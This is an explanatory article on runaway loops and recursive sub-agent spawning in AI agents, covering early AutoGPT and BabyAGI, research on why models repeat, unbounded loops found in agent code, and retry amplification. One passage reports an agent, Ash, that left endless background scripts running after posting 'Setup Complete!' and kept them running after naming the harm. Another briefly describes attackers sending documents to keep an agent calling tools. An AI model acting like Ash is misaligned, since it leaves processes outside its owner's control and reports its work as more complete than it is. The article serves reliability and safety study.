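# Runaway loops and recursive sub-agent spawning in AI agents

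## What is a runaway loop in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions one step at a time, together with a program that carries out those actions and reports the results back to the model. A runaway loop is a failure in which the agent keeps calling the model, repeating actions or starting more agents after this has stopped helping with the task, and no effective limit ends it. Each pass costs money, and if the agent can send messages or change a database, it may repeat the same damage every time. Ordinary software can also loop endlessly by accident, but an agent's next pass often depends on what the language model writes next, which nobody can predict by reading the code.

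### One small task, turn by turn

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when the town library closes on Saturdays and save the answer in a file. The language model can do neither by itself, because it only takes in and produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold (also "harness" or "agent framework"), carries out these actions. It contains the loop, the tools, the memory, the permissions and the limits.

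The scaffold first assembles the context, which is the model's entire input at a given moment. At first it contains standing instructions, a list of available tools (here a web search and a command that writes files) and the user's request. The model then outputs a tool call, which is a request for one action in a fixed format, such as "search: town library Saturday hours". The scaffold runs the search and adds the tool call and the results to the context, which completes one turn.

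On the second turn, the model reads the longer context, which now includes the opening hours, and requests a tool call to write the file. The scaffold writes it and adds a confirmation to the context. On the third turn, the model answers that the library closes at four and that the file is ready. It requests no tool, so the scaffold ends the loop.

Nothing in those three turns checked that the hours were right. The loop ended because the model produced an answer without a tool call. Jobs normally end this way in many scaffolds, so the model's own output determines when the work stops.

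Suppose the search service is down, so every search returns an error. The model may answer that it could not find the hours, or it may request the same search again. If it does, the scaffold runs the search, adds a second error to the context and calls the model again. Nothing described so far limits how many times this can repeat.

Scaffolds therefore usually offer bounds, which are limits that end the loop whatever the model writes. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched several thousand agent programs for loops without a bound. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, they list maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits (caps on how many times a process may start itself again). With a cap of twenty turns, the library agent makes at most twenty futile searches before it halts. Hou and colleagues do not count the model's own decision to stop as a bound, because the loop then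 reaches the exit in the code only if the model's output happens to meet the condition.

Long loops also cost more per turn than short ones, because the scaffold sends the whole context to the model each turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill text), the model processes 55,000 tokens in total over ten turns. Over a hundred turns it processes about five million, roughly ninety times as many.

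### AutoGPT and BabyAGI, spring 2023

Many people first ran a loop of this kind in the spring of 2023. On March 30, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of an Edinburgh company called Significant Gravitas, put Auto-GPT (later AutoGPT) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Kahn (2023) in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*. It gained 44,000 GitHub stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, in seven days, according to Xiao (2023) in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*. BabyAGI followed on April 2, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, was a venture investor in Seattle with little experience of publishing code. Both programs repeatedly called existing language models to pursue a goal that the user had typed in.

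BabyAGI was a script of about 140 lines, and Nakajima described it in the *babyagi* README as "an infinite loop". Each pass took the first task from a list, sent it to the model, stored the result, and then had the model write new tasks based on that result and reorder the list. Because the model kept adding tasks to the list it was working through, the list might never run out. Nakajima also warned in the README that running the script continuously could lead to high usage of OpenAI's paid API. As Kahn noted, the original version did not act on its answers, so a copy accidentally left running overnight could waste money but could not buy or delete anything. When the toolkit maker LangChain rebuilt BabyAGI, it added a limit, so its version stops when the task list is empty or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

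AutoGPT had wider powers. It could browse the web, write files and start other agents. By default it asked the user to approve each step, but the user could approve the next hundred steps at once or switch on a "continuous mode" that asked for no approval. In their user guide, AutoGPT's developers advised against this mode because it "may cause your AI to run forever". They also documented an optional cap on the number of continuous runs. In the project's disclaimer, they made users responsible for their own token costs and recommended setting limits or alerts on the OpenAI account. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental large charges were the most immediate risk of these programs.

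Early users soon described the behaviour that the developers had warned about. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five tutorials on Windows 11. It wrote the first, then repeatedly replaced the whole list and began again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered, until the reviewer pressed Ctrl+C. With AutoGPT, the same reviewer wrote "stop" into the goals as a precaution. Analytics India Magazine reported complaints from developers whose AutoGPT kept getting stuck in loops. In an OpenAI developer forum post titled *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a user who wanted an advertising campaign for a nonprofit described an agent that ran its "Researching" or "Brainstorming" step more than twenty times in a row and did not move on when asked to. These anecdotes are consistent with one another, but they don't show how often loops occur.

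### How people run agents in 2026

AutoGPT was an experiment that people mostly watched. By 2026, people were giving agents real work and letting them do it unsupervised. Coding agents edit files, run tests, read the errors and try again, sometimes for hours. Some developers deliberately repeat the same instruction to an agent until the tests pass.

Other agents have no finishing point. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents around the clock for two weeks, each with its own virtual machine, an email account and the ability to run commands on the machine. They used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that can start an agent in two ways without a message from a person. By default, a "heartbeat" starts a turn every 30 minutes, in which the model goes through a checklist and replies with a fixed phrase if nothing needs doing. "Cron jobs" start a task at a set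 time.

In practice this autonomy was unreliable. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely gave themselves further work unless a person had told them to. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent was more likely to wait for instructions than to run away. Even so, the possible consequences of a runaway loop had become more serious. The commentary *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw* argues in its subtitle that the agents now work, "and that's the problem". When AutoGPT looped, it mostly used up its owner's credit, but an agent with a mailbox and a command line can repeat actions that other people notice.

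### Repeated actions, endless retries, multiplying agents

The simplest runaway loop is a single agent repeating a step. In a bug report titled *Cursor Auto mode enter and endless loop of of let me check*, a user of the coding tool Cursor described leaving the computer for about ten minutes and returning to find the agent still writing variations on "let me check". *Agent mode can enter infinite execution loop*, an entry in the public bug tracker of the game engine company Unity, describes a similar fault in Unity's own assistant. The assistant occasionally runs without ever finishing a simple debugging task for which it has little context, and the user has to stop it and retry. Unity's entry is better evidence than a forum complaint because it comes from the vendor, but neither report gives the frequency of the loops.

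How much harm such repetition does depends on the action. Repeating an idempotent action, such as searching for a library's opening hours, has the same effect as doing it once. Emailing the librarian is not idempotent, because each repeat sends another email.

Unlimited retries look similar from outside, but the repetition comes from the scaffold's code, not the model's choices. Brief network and service failures are common, so retrying is usually the right response, but it becomes a problem when the failure is permanent. For example, a scaffold may require the model's answer in a strict format and ask again whenever an answer does not fit. If no answer ever fits, the scaffold keeps asking, and the owner pays for every attempt.

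Agents can also start more agents, as AutoGPT already could, and a command in the model's answer is enough to do it. In an example from *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the model's answer contains a command to start an agent named "Idea Generator" and have it invent stories about flowers. An agent that another agent starts to do part of its work is called a sub-agent. The sub-agent in the example has its own context, and the person who posted it complained that the results of the previous step did not reach the sub-agent. Fan-out is how many sub-agents one agent starts, and depth is how many levels of sub-agents there are below the first agent. If sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, the number of agents can multiply with every level, while a single agent that repeats itself keeps spending at roughly the same rate. Agents can also keep each other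 running without starting new ones, like the two that exchanged messages for at least nine days after Shapira and colleagues arranged for each to answer the other.

Another case fits none of these descriptions well, because the agent itself stops. In the same trial, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch that file for signs that it had gone stale. The request was a trap, because each check changed the file Ash was checking. Ash wrote one script to update the file and another to monitor it, started both in the background and posted "Setup Complete!" Both scripts were infinite loops. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. A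 cap on turns would not have helped, because Ash had finished its turns and the scripts were repeating outside the agent loop, where the cap does not apply.

### Long work or a runaway?

The length of a run is a poor guide to whether it is a runaway loop. One agent in that trial worked usefully for several hours to set up an email service by itself, comparing providers, discovering that some of its assumptions were wrong and fixing one problem after another. AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build a website for the Tom's Hardware reviewer, who thought little of the pages, but it delivered them and finished. BabyAGI's tutorials were a runaway loop within minutes. Identifying a runaway depends on whether the repetition still makes progress and, if it does not, whether a bound will end it.

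Progress is the harder of the two to judge. Counting identical steps is unreliable, because an agent that checks once a minute whether a long computation has finished will rightly make the same call dozens of times. BabyAGI, by contrast, produced a new list of topics on each pass, so it appeared to be making progress. A model that judges one task correctly may also misjudge the next. Before the experiment with the two scripts, the researcher had asked Ash to check its files for recent changes and to keep checking until there were none. Ash found one changed file, checked again at lengthening intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped. After one change to the request, the same agent produced the endless scripts.

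It is easier to establish whether a loop has a bound than whether a run is making progress, because an engineer can usually check for a bound in the code and settings. Hou and colleagues treat loops as a normal part of agents and count one as a failure when no effective bound covers the repeated steps. They exclude runs that merely fail to make progress, because that cannot be determined from the source code alone.

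A loop can have a limit but make no progress, or the reverse. If an agent gets nowhere under a cap of twenty turns, the owner has limited the waste in advance. An agent that works well without a limit does no harm until it meets an error that never clears, and then only a person who happens to be watching can stop it. In the Cursor case, the user wasn't watching for ten minutes.

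## Why does a language model repeat itself instead of stopping?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model picks one and adds it to the text the model continues from. The answer ends when the program picks a special end-of-answer token, so stopping depends on how probable that token is at that step. An agent can fail to stop for the same reason, because its run normally ends when the model finishes an answer without requesting a tool call. If the text so far makes another "let me check" more probable than an ending, the model will probably write "let me check" again.

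### Repetition makes more repetition probable

In ordinary writing, a line that has appeared five times in a row, such as a log entry, will probably appear a sixth time, and a model trained on such writing learns this pattern. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggest that a few very repetitive documents in the training data could be enough to teach it. They tested this by training a small model from scratch to find routes through simple graphs. In one training example per thousand, the route went back and forth between the same two points. The model began its own routes normally, but once it had gone back and forth a few times, the probability that it would do so again climbed towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

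A similar build-up occurs in models that people use. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined it in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters, a rough measure of size) and a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek derived from its R1. When word-for-word repetition begins, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero. Its internal activations for the same word also become nearly identical from one repeat to the next.

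Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Both models give most of the weight to the very start of the text and the most recent tokens. This is normally efficient, but once repeated text fills the recent stretch, the model draws mainly on its own repeats and gives little weight to the useful work in between. Attention to the repeats rises as a loop goes on, which fits the explanation, but this correlation doesn't show that attention keeps the loop going.

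Repetition also depends on how the program picks tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so if repeating is even slightly more probable than the alternatives, the model repeats every time. At higher temperatures, the program sometimes takes a less probable token, which may break the loop.

### Reasoning models brought the fault back

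Repetition was a well-known fault of early models such as GPT-2. It became less severe as models grew and as developers improved the data for instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. It returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Those chains include restating the problem, backtracking and starting over, so a model that learns to imitate them also learns to return to earlier points in its reasoning.

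Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as looping if the same stretch of roughly 30 words appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at temperature 0 and looped less as the temperature rose. Three of them were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of a stronger model, a method called distillation. These looped in 76% of answers at 1.5B parameters, 49% at 7B and 37% at 32B. The instruction-tuned counterparts of some of the models barely looped.

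Most models looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another distilled model, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. It looped on 30% of problems overall, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

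Their graph experiments show how such errors can produce a loop. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier point 30% of the time, and that the student cannot distinguish the correct step from four others. Training the student to match the teacher on average makes it spread the 70% evenly over the five steps, so each gets 14%, while going back keeps its 30%. Going back is now the most probable move, and at temperature 0 the student makes it every time. More generally, if the teacher goes back with probability *p* and the student cannot distinguish *n* candidate steps, the student gets stuck whenever *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*n*.

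Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. In their experiment, a model that had to choose among five long branches reached the goal in about 5% of attempts at temperature 0, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. With shorter branches, which are easier to learn, the loops vanished. Raising the temperature also reduced them, but the model still hadn't learned the right branch. In a version where the teacher sometimes explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 succeeded about 72% of the time, while the teacher almost always succeeded. The model's routes averaged 67 tokens, against 25 for a perfect learner.

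Loops also appeared when nothing was hard to learn. When the teacher chose among the five branches at random, the student learned to favor some branches slightly, and it tended to favor the same one each time it returned to the fork. At temperature 0 it kept re-entering the same branch and reached the goal in 44% of attempts. At every higher temperature tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time. Similarly, on a real AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept making the same mistake, running into a contradiction and starting again.

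These graphs are much simpler than mathematics, and Pipis and colleagues don't claim that they capture everything that happens in a real reasoning model. In one real case that looks quite different, Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. The researchers read the answers and found that the models had often solved the problem and presented the result, then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely.

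### Loops can begin before the words repeat

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a test meant to provoke loops. It has 700 problems, 100 in each of seven categories. Three categories require long arithmetic, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and four require step-by-step logic, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The instructions forbid the model to skip steps. Duan and colleagues counted numerical loops, in which repeated digits run on for more than 500 tokens, separately from statement loops, in which whole sentences recur.

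Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, including those without reasoning training. Base and instruction-tuned models produced statement loops in at most 3% of answers, while open reasoning models did so in 4% to 45%. This is consistent with the idea that training on chains of thought brought the fault back. These rates are for models under stress, and the same open reasoning models looped in at most 10% of answers on AIME problems from 2025.

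A numerical loop usually starts because the calculation produces repeating digits, such as a long run of zeros, which fill the recent context. A statement loop starts when the model cannot solve the problem and does not end the answer, so it writes one sentence after another beginning with "But" or "Wait". At first these sentences make much the same points in different words, so the reasoning repeats before the text does.

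That delay makes a warning possible. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token, to score how much each sentence resembles a loop. Their program keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed the average for normal answers, with a minimum of zero, and raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the repetition began, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead.

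The detector also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. That would be a serious problem in everyday use, where loops are much rarer than in a test set that is half loops. If one answer in twenty loops, and a detector catches 74% of loops but wrongly flags 28% of normal answers, about seven of every eight alarms will be false. Only whoever runs the model can read its hidden states, so a customer of a closed model could not use the method.

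### From repeated text to repeated actions

A text loop happens within one answer, and a length limit ends it. An agent can also loop across many answers that each finish properly. Its explanations may change from turn to turn while it repeats the same tool call.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this second fault in *DeLoop*. They count a step as a loop if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result, and define the loop rate as the share of runs with at least one such step. Most of their tests use CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that an agent solves by calling small tools. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool found the next unvisited server and another marked a server as visited. The agent ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so each search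 returned the same coordinates. It marked the server later in the run.

One cause of repetition is that the model's context no longer contains a record of what it has already done. Chen and colleagues took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's runs and had the model choose its next action at each point, both with its latest completed call in the context and with that call deleted. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the call was in the context and in 48.8% when it was deleted.

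Scaffolds routinely remove records of past actions, since many replace the older part of the context with a summary when it grows too long. Summarizing the history raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate on CodeGym from 29.0% to 57.3%, even though the summary instruction asked for a list of executed actions. When the summaries included an explicit ledger of past actions, the agent still looped in 62.7% of runs. Forgetting doesn't explain every loop, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context.

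Repeating a call is sometimes right, which makes the behaviour hard to train away completely. Chen and colleagues also looked at points where a call had earlier returned a different result, making a retry reasonable. With the record in view, Qwen3-8B repeated the call 52% of the time at these points, against 17% at points where its earlier runs had looped. The model distinguishes a finished action from one worth retrying, but imperfectly. An error message containing "try again" makes it more likely to retry, whether or not the fault will clear.

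An agent may also start looping because of a false belief. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models ran a vending-machine business in long simulations. Runs typically failed after the agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it had not. The agent then got stuck in loops that had little to do with the business, or abandoned the task. This happened even to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model in the test. A full context window did not explain the failures, since performance usually stalled well after the window had filled. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls this change from coherent but mistaken work to incoherent looping a "meltdown", and proposes detecting it from how varied the agent's recent tool calls are.

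Some tasks give the model no clear point at which to finish. "Keep improving the report" has no checkable end, unlike "find the library's Saturday hours". Agents can also fail to finish when they already have an answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a guard for agents that repeatedly submit the same answer. After three submissions in a row with no other work in between, a second model judges whether the answers mean the same thing, and if they do, the guard ends the run.

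Confusion about who wrote a message can have a similar effect. An agent that watches a shared channel may come across its own earlier posts. Unless the scaffold labels them, the model can identify the writer only from the wording and may reply as if someone else had written them. Shapira and colleagues set two agents to answer each other, and these kept replying without any such confusion because each reply arrived as a new message to answer.

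### A failed search, turn by turn

Several of these causes can combine in one small job. For example, the library agent's broken search service might return an empty list instead of an error.

On turn one, the agent searches for "town library Saturday hours" and gets an empty list. An empty list usually means that no page matched, so the model sensibly tries "library opening times" on turn two and adds the name of the town on turn three. Both searches also come back empty. By Chen and colleagues' definition, the agent has not looped yet, because each call was new.

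On turn four, the model has run out of obvious wordings and goes back to the first one. It would do better to test the tool with a query that is sure to return results, or to tell the user that the search seems to be broken. But nothing in the context mentions a fault in the service. Only a few of the many possible moves are useful, while another search is easy and familiar, like the step backwards in the graph experiments.

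By turn ten, the context contains nine searches and nine empty lists, and that pattern makes a tenth search more likely. The context then reaches its limit, and the scaffold prompts the model for a summary. The model writes that the user wants the Saturday hours and that searches have found nothing so far. The summary is accurate but omits which searches the agent tried. On turn eleven, the agent searches for "town library Saturday hours".

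An accurate error message helps only if the model treats it as a reason to stop. An agent that receives "Service unavailable, please try again later" may repeat the call immediately, because the scaffold starts the next turn at once and the agent has no built-in sense of time passing. Whether the loop then ends depends on the limits in the surrounding code.

### Do stronger models loop less?

Older agents looped often. Chen and colleagues cite AgentBench, a 2024 test in which agents exceeded their step limits mainly because they repeated earlier content. They also cite Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which lists step repetition among the ways teams of agents fail.

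Evidence on whether a model's size affects looping in text is mixed. Duan and colleagues report no significant link, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Duan and colleagues' own results may partly reconcile the two findings. Among the Qwen3 models, statement loops fell from 10% of answers at 8B to 4% at 32B, while numerical loops rose from 19% to 26%, so the total hardly changed. The two teams also used different settings. Pipis and colleagues compared sizes at temperature 0, while Duan and colleagues' main results for open models come from temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty. Closed models did better on LoopBench, but their rates varied. In their reasoning modes, Claude Opus 4.1 looped in 5% of answers and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in 23%, mostly on numbers.

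The improvement is clearer for repeated actions. *TIDE* (2026) tested 17 models in five simulated environments and measured the share of actions that repeated a cycle the agent had just completed. Mistral-7B spent 63% of its actions this way in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent at most 0.2% in every environment. Larger models in a family usually looped less, although Qwen3's instruction-tuned 30B model looped slightly more than the 4B one in FrozenLake. The same model could also do well on some tasks and worse on others. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b looped in at most 1% of its actions on three puzzles but in over 9% on household and shopping tasks.

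Chen and colleagues tested newer models with a measure that is easier to trigger, since it counts a whole run as looping after a single useless repeat. The models' loop rates on CodeGym were as follows.

| Model | Full history | Summarized history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
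| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least, but on tasks long enough to trigger a summary, summaries raised its loop rate from 33.1% to 61.9%. The researchers forced summaries after only 1,400 tokens for the Gemini models and 4,096 for the others, far fewer than a working agent can usually keep, so these rates aren't forecasts for deployed agents.

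Runs with loops also failed more often than runs without them (59.5% against 33.4% across six Qwen3 and Gemini models). *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found a similar link in a model that controls joints (a correlation of −0.69 between looping and success), along with signs that moderate noise in its observations reduced loops, much as a higher temperature does in text. However, hard tasks could cause both looping and failure. Chen and colleagues partly separated the effects of looping and task difficulty by training models to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the repeated one. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. At 14B and 32B, success rose by about seven points. The smallest model, then, was mostly already stuck when it looped, while loops caused some of the larger models' failures.

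Longer jobs may cancel part of the gain from better models. When given its full history, Qwen3-8B wasted 2.3% of its first five steps on loops and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. The later figure comes only from runs that lasted that long, which were probably the harder ones. Even an agent with a 0.1% chance of uselessly repeating a call at each step would, if the steps were independent, do so at least once in 63% of thousand-step jobs, though a single wasted call is usually harmless.

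## Why does the surrounding program let the repetition continue?

A language model can output a request for another search, but only the scaffold can run it. The scaffold is mostly ordinary code that an engineer can read in advance, and Hou and colleagues looked for the fault in that code. They define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or "state-growing" actions without an effective stopping bound. A feedback path leads from the result of a step back to the same step, as when a search result enters the context and the scaffold calls the model again. Costly actions include model calls and agent starts. State-growing actions add to the data the program carries between passes, usually the context.

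The definition describes the code, so an agent can contain such a loop for years without running away. The loop runs away only if the model's outputs keep triggering another step, either on their own or because an outsider causes them to. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot change the program but can send it a document, a web address or a bug report that keeps the model calling tools.

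### A web search that the model controls

Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source platform for business AI applications with about 12,000 GitHub stars, according to Star History's *dataelement/bisheng*. One function in bisheng handles Moonshot AI's Kimi models, which can search the web through a built-in tool. The function sends the conversation to the model and reads the "finish reason", a label returned with each answer. If the label is "tool_calls", the model is requesting a tool. When that tool is the web search, the function adds the request and a matching tool message to the conversation and calls the model again. It returns the answer once the label is something else, such as "stop".

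The function has no counter or timeout, so the loop ends only when the model produces an answer with a different label. The loop also repeats if the label is missing.

Each search adds to the text the model must process on the next pass. In a sample run in Kimi's developer documentation, the results of one search took up 13,046 tokens. If every search returned that much and all the results stayed in the conversation, the 77th search would overflow the million-token context window that the documentation gives for the K3 model, and the model would have processed about 38 million tokens by then. The next request would presumably fail and end the loop, although another part of the program might respond by starting over.

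The same code can also loop without filling the context window. If the model asks for any tool other than the web search, the function stops processing the model's requests and adds nothing to the conversation. Hou and colleagues point out that this ends only the inner loop. The label is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop sends the model exactly the same conversation again. At temperature 0, the model will most likely make the same request.

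The developers had a good reason to write a loop, since nobody can know in advance how many tool calls a question will need. Kimi's guide to tool calls explains that the model typically makes more than one, for example a search followed by a request to open one of the pages it found. Moonshot's sample code for web search contains nearly the same loop as bisheng, also without a cap, which suggests that bisheng's developers started from it. The sample is safer in one respect, because it adds an error message to the conversation when the model requests an unknown tool, which at least gives the model something new to respond to.

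### A limit in the wrong place

Some agents have a limit and can still loop forever, because the limit counts something other than the repeated step. Hou and colleagues found an example in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a blueprint for other developers. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, with no limit on these retries.

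LangChain's tutorial *Build a Customer Support Bot* contains the same loop with the same message. It uses LangGraph, a LangChain framework in which developers define an agent as a graph of steps. LangGraph stops a run after a set number of steps, but the tutorial's assistant is a single step with the loop inside it. If the model returned only empty answers, the agent would never finish that step, and the step count would never reach the limit. A cap on turns would fail to stop Bisheng's search loop for the same reason, because the rest of the program treats the whole loop as one call to the model.

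A limit on an inner agent also fails to cover a loop around it. Suppose a program starts a writing agent with a cap of twenty turns, has another model review the draft, and restarts the writer if the reviewer rejects it. Each restart sets the turn counter back to zero, and the cap doesn't limit the number of drafts, so a reviewer that rejects every draft keeps both models running. A cap of five drafts would hold the writer to a hundred turns in total. A single turn limit for the whole job would also work, as long as restarts don't reset the count. Hou and colleagues accept an inner cap as a bound on the outer loop only if it controls every path around that loop.

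### How the scanner checks for a bound

A search for loop commands in the source code would miss many of these cases. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can connect the assistant to its tools and the tools back to the assistant, and the framework repeats the cycle without any visible loop in the developer's code. Hou and colleagues therefore built a scanner, IAL-Scan, that first translates each project into a common list of facts. The list records where the program calls a model or a tool, where it adds to the context, what decides whether it continues, and which limits it sets.

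The scanner then builds a graph in which arrows show how one part of the program can lead to another, including through retries and handoffs between agents. It looks for groups of parts that can all reach one another, since a program can repeat itself only within such a group. It keeps a group if an agent can reach it from its starting point and if it contains actions that are costly or add to the program's state. For each group it keeps, the scanner classifies what determines whether the repetition continues, such as fixed code, the model's output, a tool result or an error.

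Next, the scanner checks whether a limit constrains the loop or something that encloses it. Limits that a framework applies by default count, unless the developer has disabled them or the loop bypasses them. In the bisheng example, the scanner records the exit but marks it as dependent on the model, so the loop remains uncovered. For doubtful cases, GPT-5.5 then reads the relevant code and may discard a candidate but not add one.

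### Sixty-eight loops in 47 projects

Hou and colleagues ran the scanner on 6,549 public Python repositories that use at least one of eight agent frameworks and have at least one GitHub star. They excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The scanner found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report independently and agreed on 94.6% of them before discussing the rest. They confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects. In the other six reports, the code had a working limit that the scanner had missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

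| Pattern | What sends the program round again | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without a bound | An error or a rejected answer | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a bound | Another tool request, or no usable answer | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between agents without a turn limit | A message from another agent | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective bound | A step that leads back to an earlier one | 9 | 8 |
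| Message re-entry without a bound | A message that comes back as new input | 7 | 2 |
| Runner, delegation or evaluator feedback | An agent or evaluator that hands work back | 5 | 4 |

A single loop can have several causes. By definition, all 68 loops lack a strong bound. In 28 of them, tool results drive the retries, and in 26 the model's output determines when the loop stops, as in bisheng. Hou and colleagues also list a missing exit for 23 and a growing context or other stored state for 19.

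One of the retry loops, in a project called LiteRAG, closely matches the strict-format failure described earlier. Its planner keeps asking the model for a plan until the program can parse the reply. The code silently discards parsing errors, and it also asks the model again when a plan is rejected.

Two frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen, account for 45 of the 68 loops, but that may reflect their popularity as much as their design.

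The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the corpus. Hou and colleagues examined the code and did not measure how often these agents loop in use, so this figure is not the share of agents that run away. A project with a cap of a thousand turns passes the scan even if its agent wastes nine hundred of them. The scan also leaves out agents written in other languages or without one of the eight frameworks.

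The true number of unbounded loops in the corpus is probably higher than 68. Hou and colleagues compared their scanner with a coding agent and with a language model that read the files one by one, and found seven loops that the scanner had missed. The comparison covered only the 264 projects in which the scanner had already found a candidate, so nobody knows how many it missed in the other 6,285. The number of reports also depends on the model that discards candidates. Three repeat scans with GPT-5.5 reported 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, while three other models kept between 41 and 54.

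The numbers also don't show how many of the loops could do harm outside the program. Hou and colleagues name repeated external side effects as a danger, but the impacts they count are API costs (65 loops), an overloaded model service (65), a full context window (19) and exhausted rate limits on outside tools (5). These categories don't distinguish a loop that repeats a search from one that repeats a payment.

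### Retries that multiply

Long before AI agents existed, software engineers learned that the total number of retries can get out of hand even when every part of a system has a limit. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), gives an example in which a user's click passes through code in the browser, then a frontend server, then a backend server, which queries a database. Each of the three layers makes up to four attempts. If the database is overloaded and every query fails, each attempt by one layer triggers four by the next, so one click produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries. With *a* attempts at each of *n* layers, the total is *aⁿ*. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a stack of five layers with three tries each, which multiplies the load by 243.

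Each developer set a reasonable limit of four, but the limits multiply. The total of 64 appears nowhere in the code, and the program reaches it only when everything below fails at once.

An agent adds layers to this stack. The client library a tool uses to contact a service may retry by itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a library that does this. The scaffold may retry a failed tool call, and the model may request the same call again on the next turn. Unlike the other layers, the model has no fixed number of attempts, so only a cap on the loop limits how much it multiplies the total. Suppose the library agent has a cap of twenty turns, and its scaffold and client library each make four attempts. If the model searches on every turn, the broken search service can receive 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 requests before the cap ends the run.

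Retries can also prolong the failure they respond to. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later on top of the normal traffic. The server then rejects 200, and 300 the second after that, although users are sending no more requests than before. If the server crashes, its requests move to other servers and may overload those too.

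The usual remedy for failures of this kind is exponential backoff, in which the program waits longer after each failure. If the waits start at one second and double each time, ten of them take about 17 minutes. Engineers add random variation, called jitter, so that clients that failed together don't all retry at the same moment. Backoff slows a loop but doesn't end it, because programs usually cap the waits to keep them from growing very long, and clients then keep retrying at the capped rate. The Amazon Builders' Library therefore recommends limiting the number of attempts as well.

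A retry budget sets a shared limit on retries across many requests. In Google's example, one server process may retry 60 times a minute, and failures beyond that limit are final. A 2018 talk at a USENIX conference suggested a proportion instead, such as allowing retries to make up at most 10% of outgoing requests. If each of three layers kept to that 10% limit, the load on the database could rise to about 1.4 times its normal level, compared with 64 times in the first example. AWS's client libraries include such a limit, called a "retry quota", in their default mode, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*. Google and Amazon also advise engineers to retry at only one layer where possible, and not to retry errors that retrying cannot fix, such as a malformed request.

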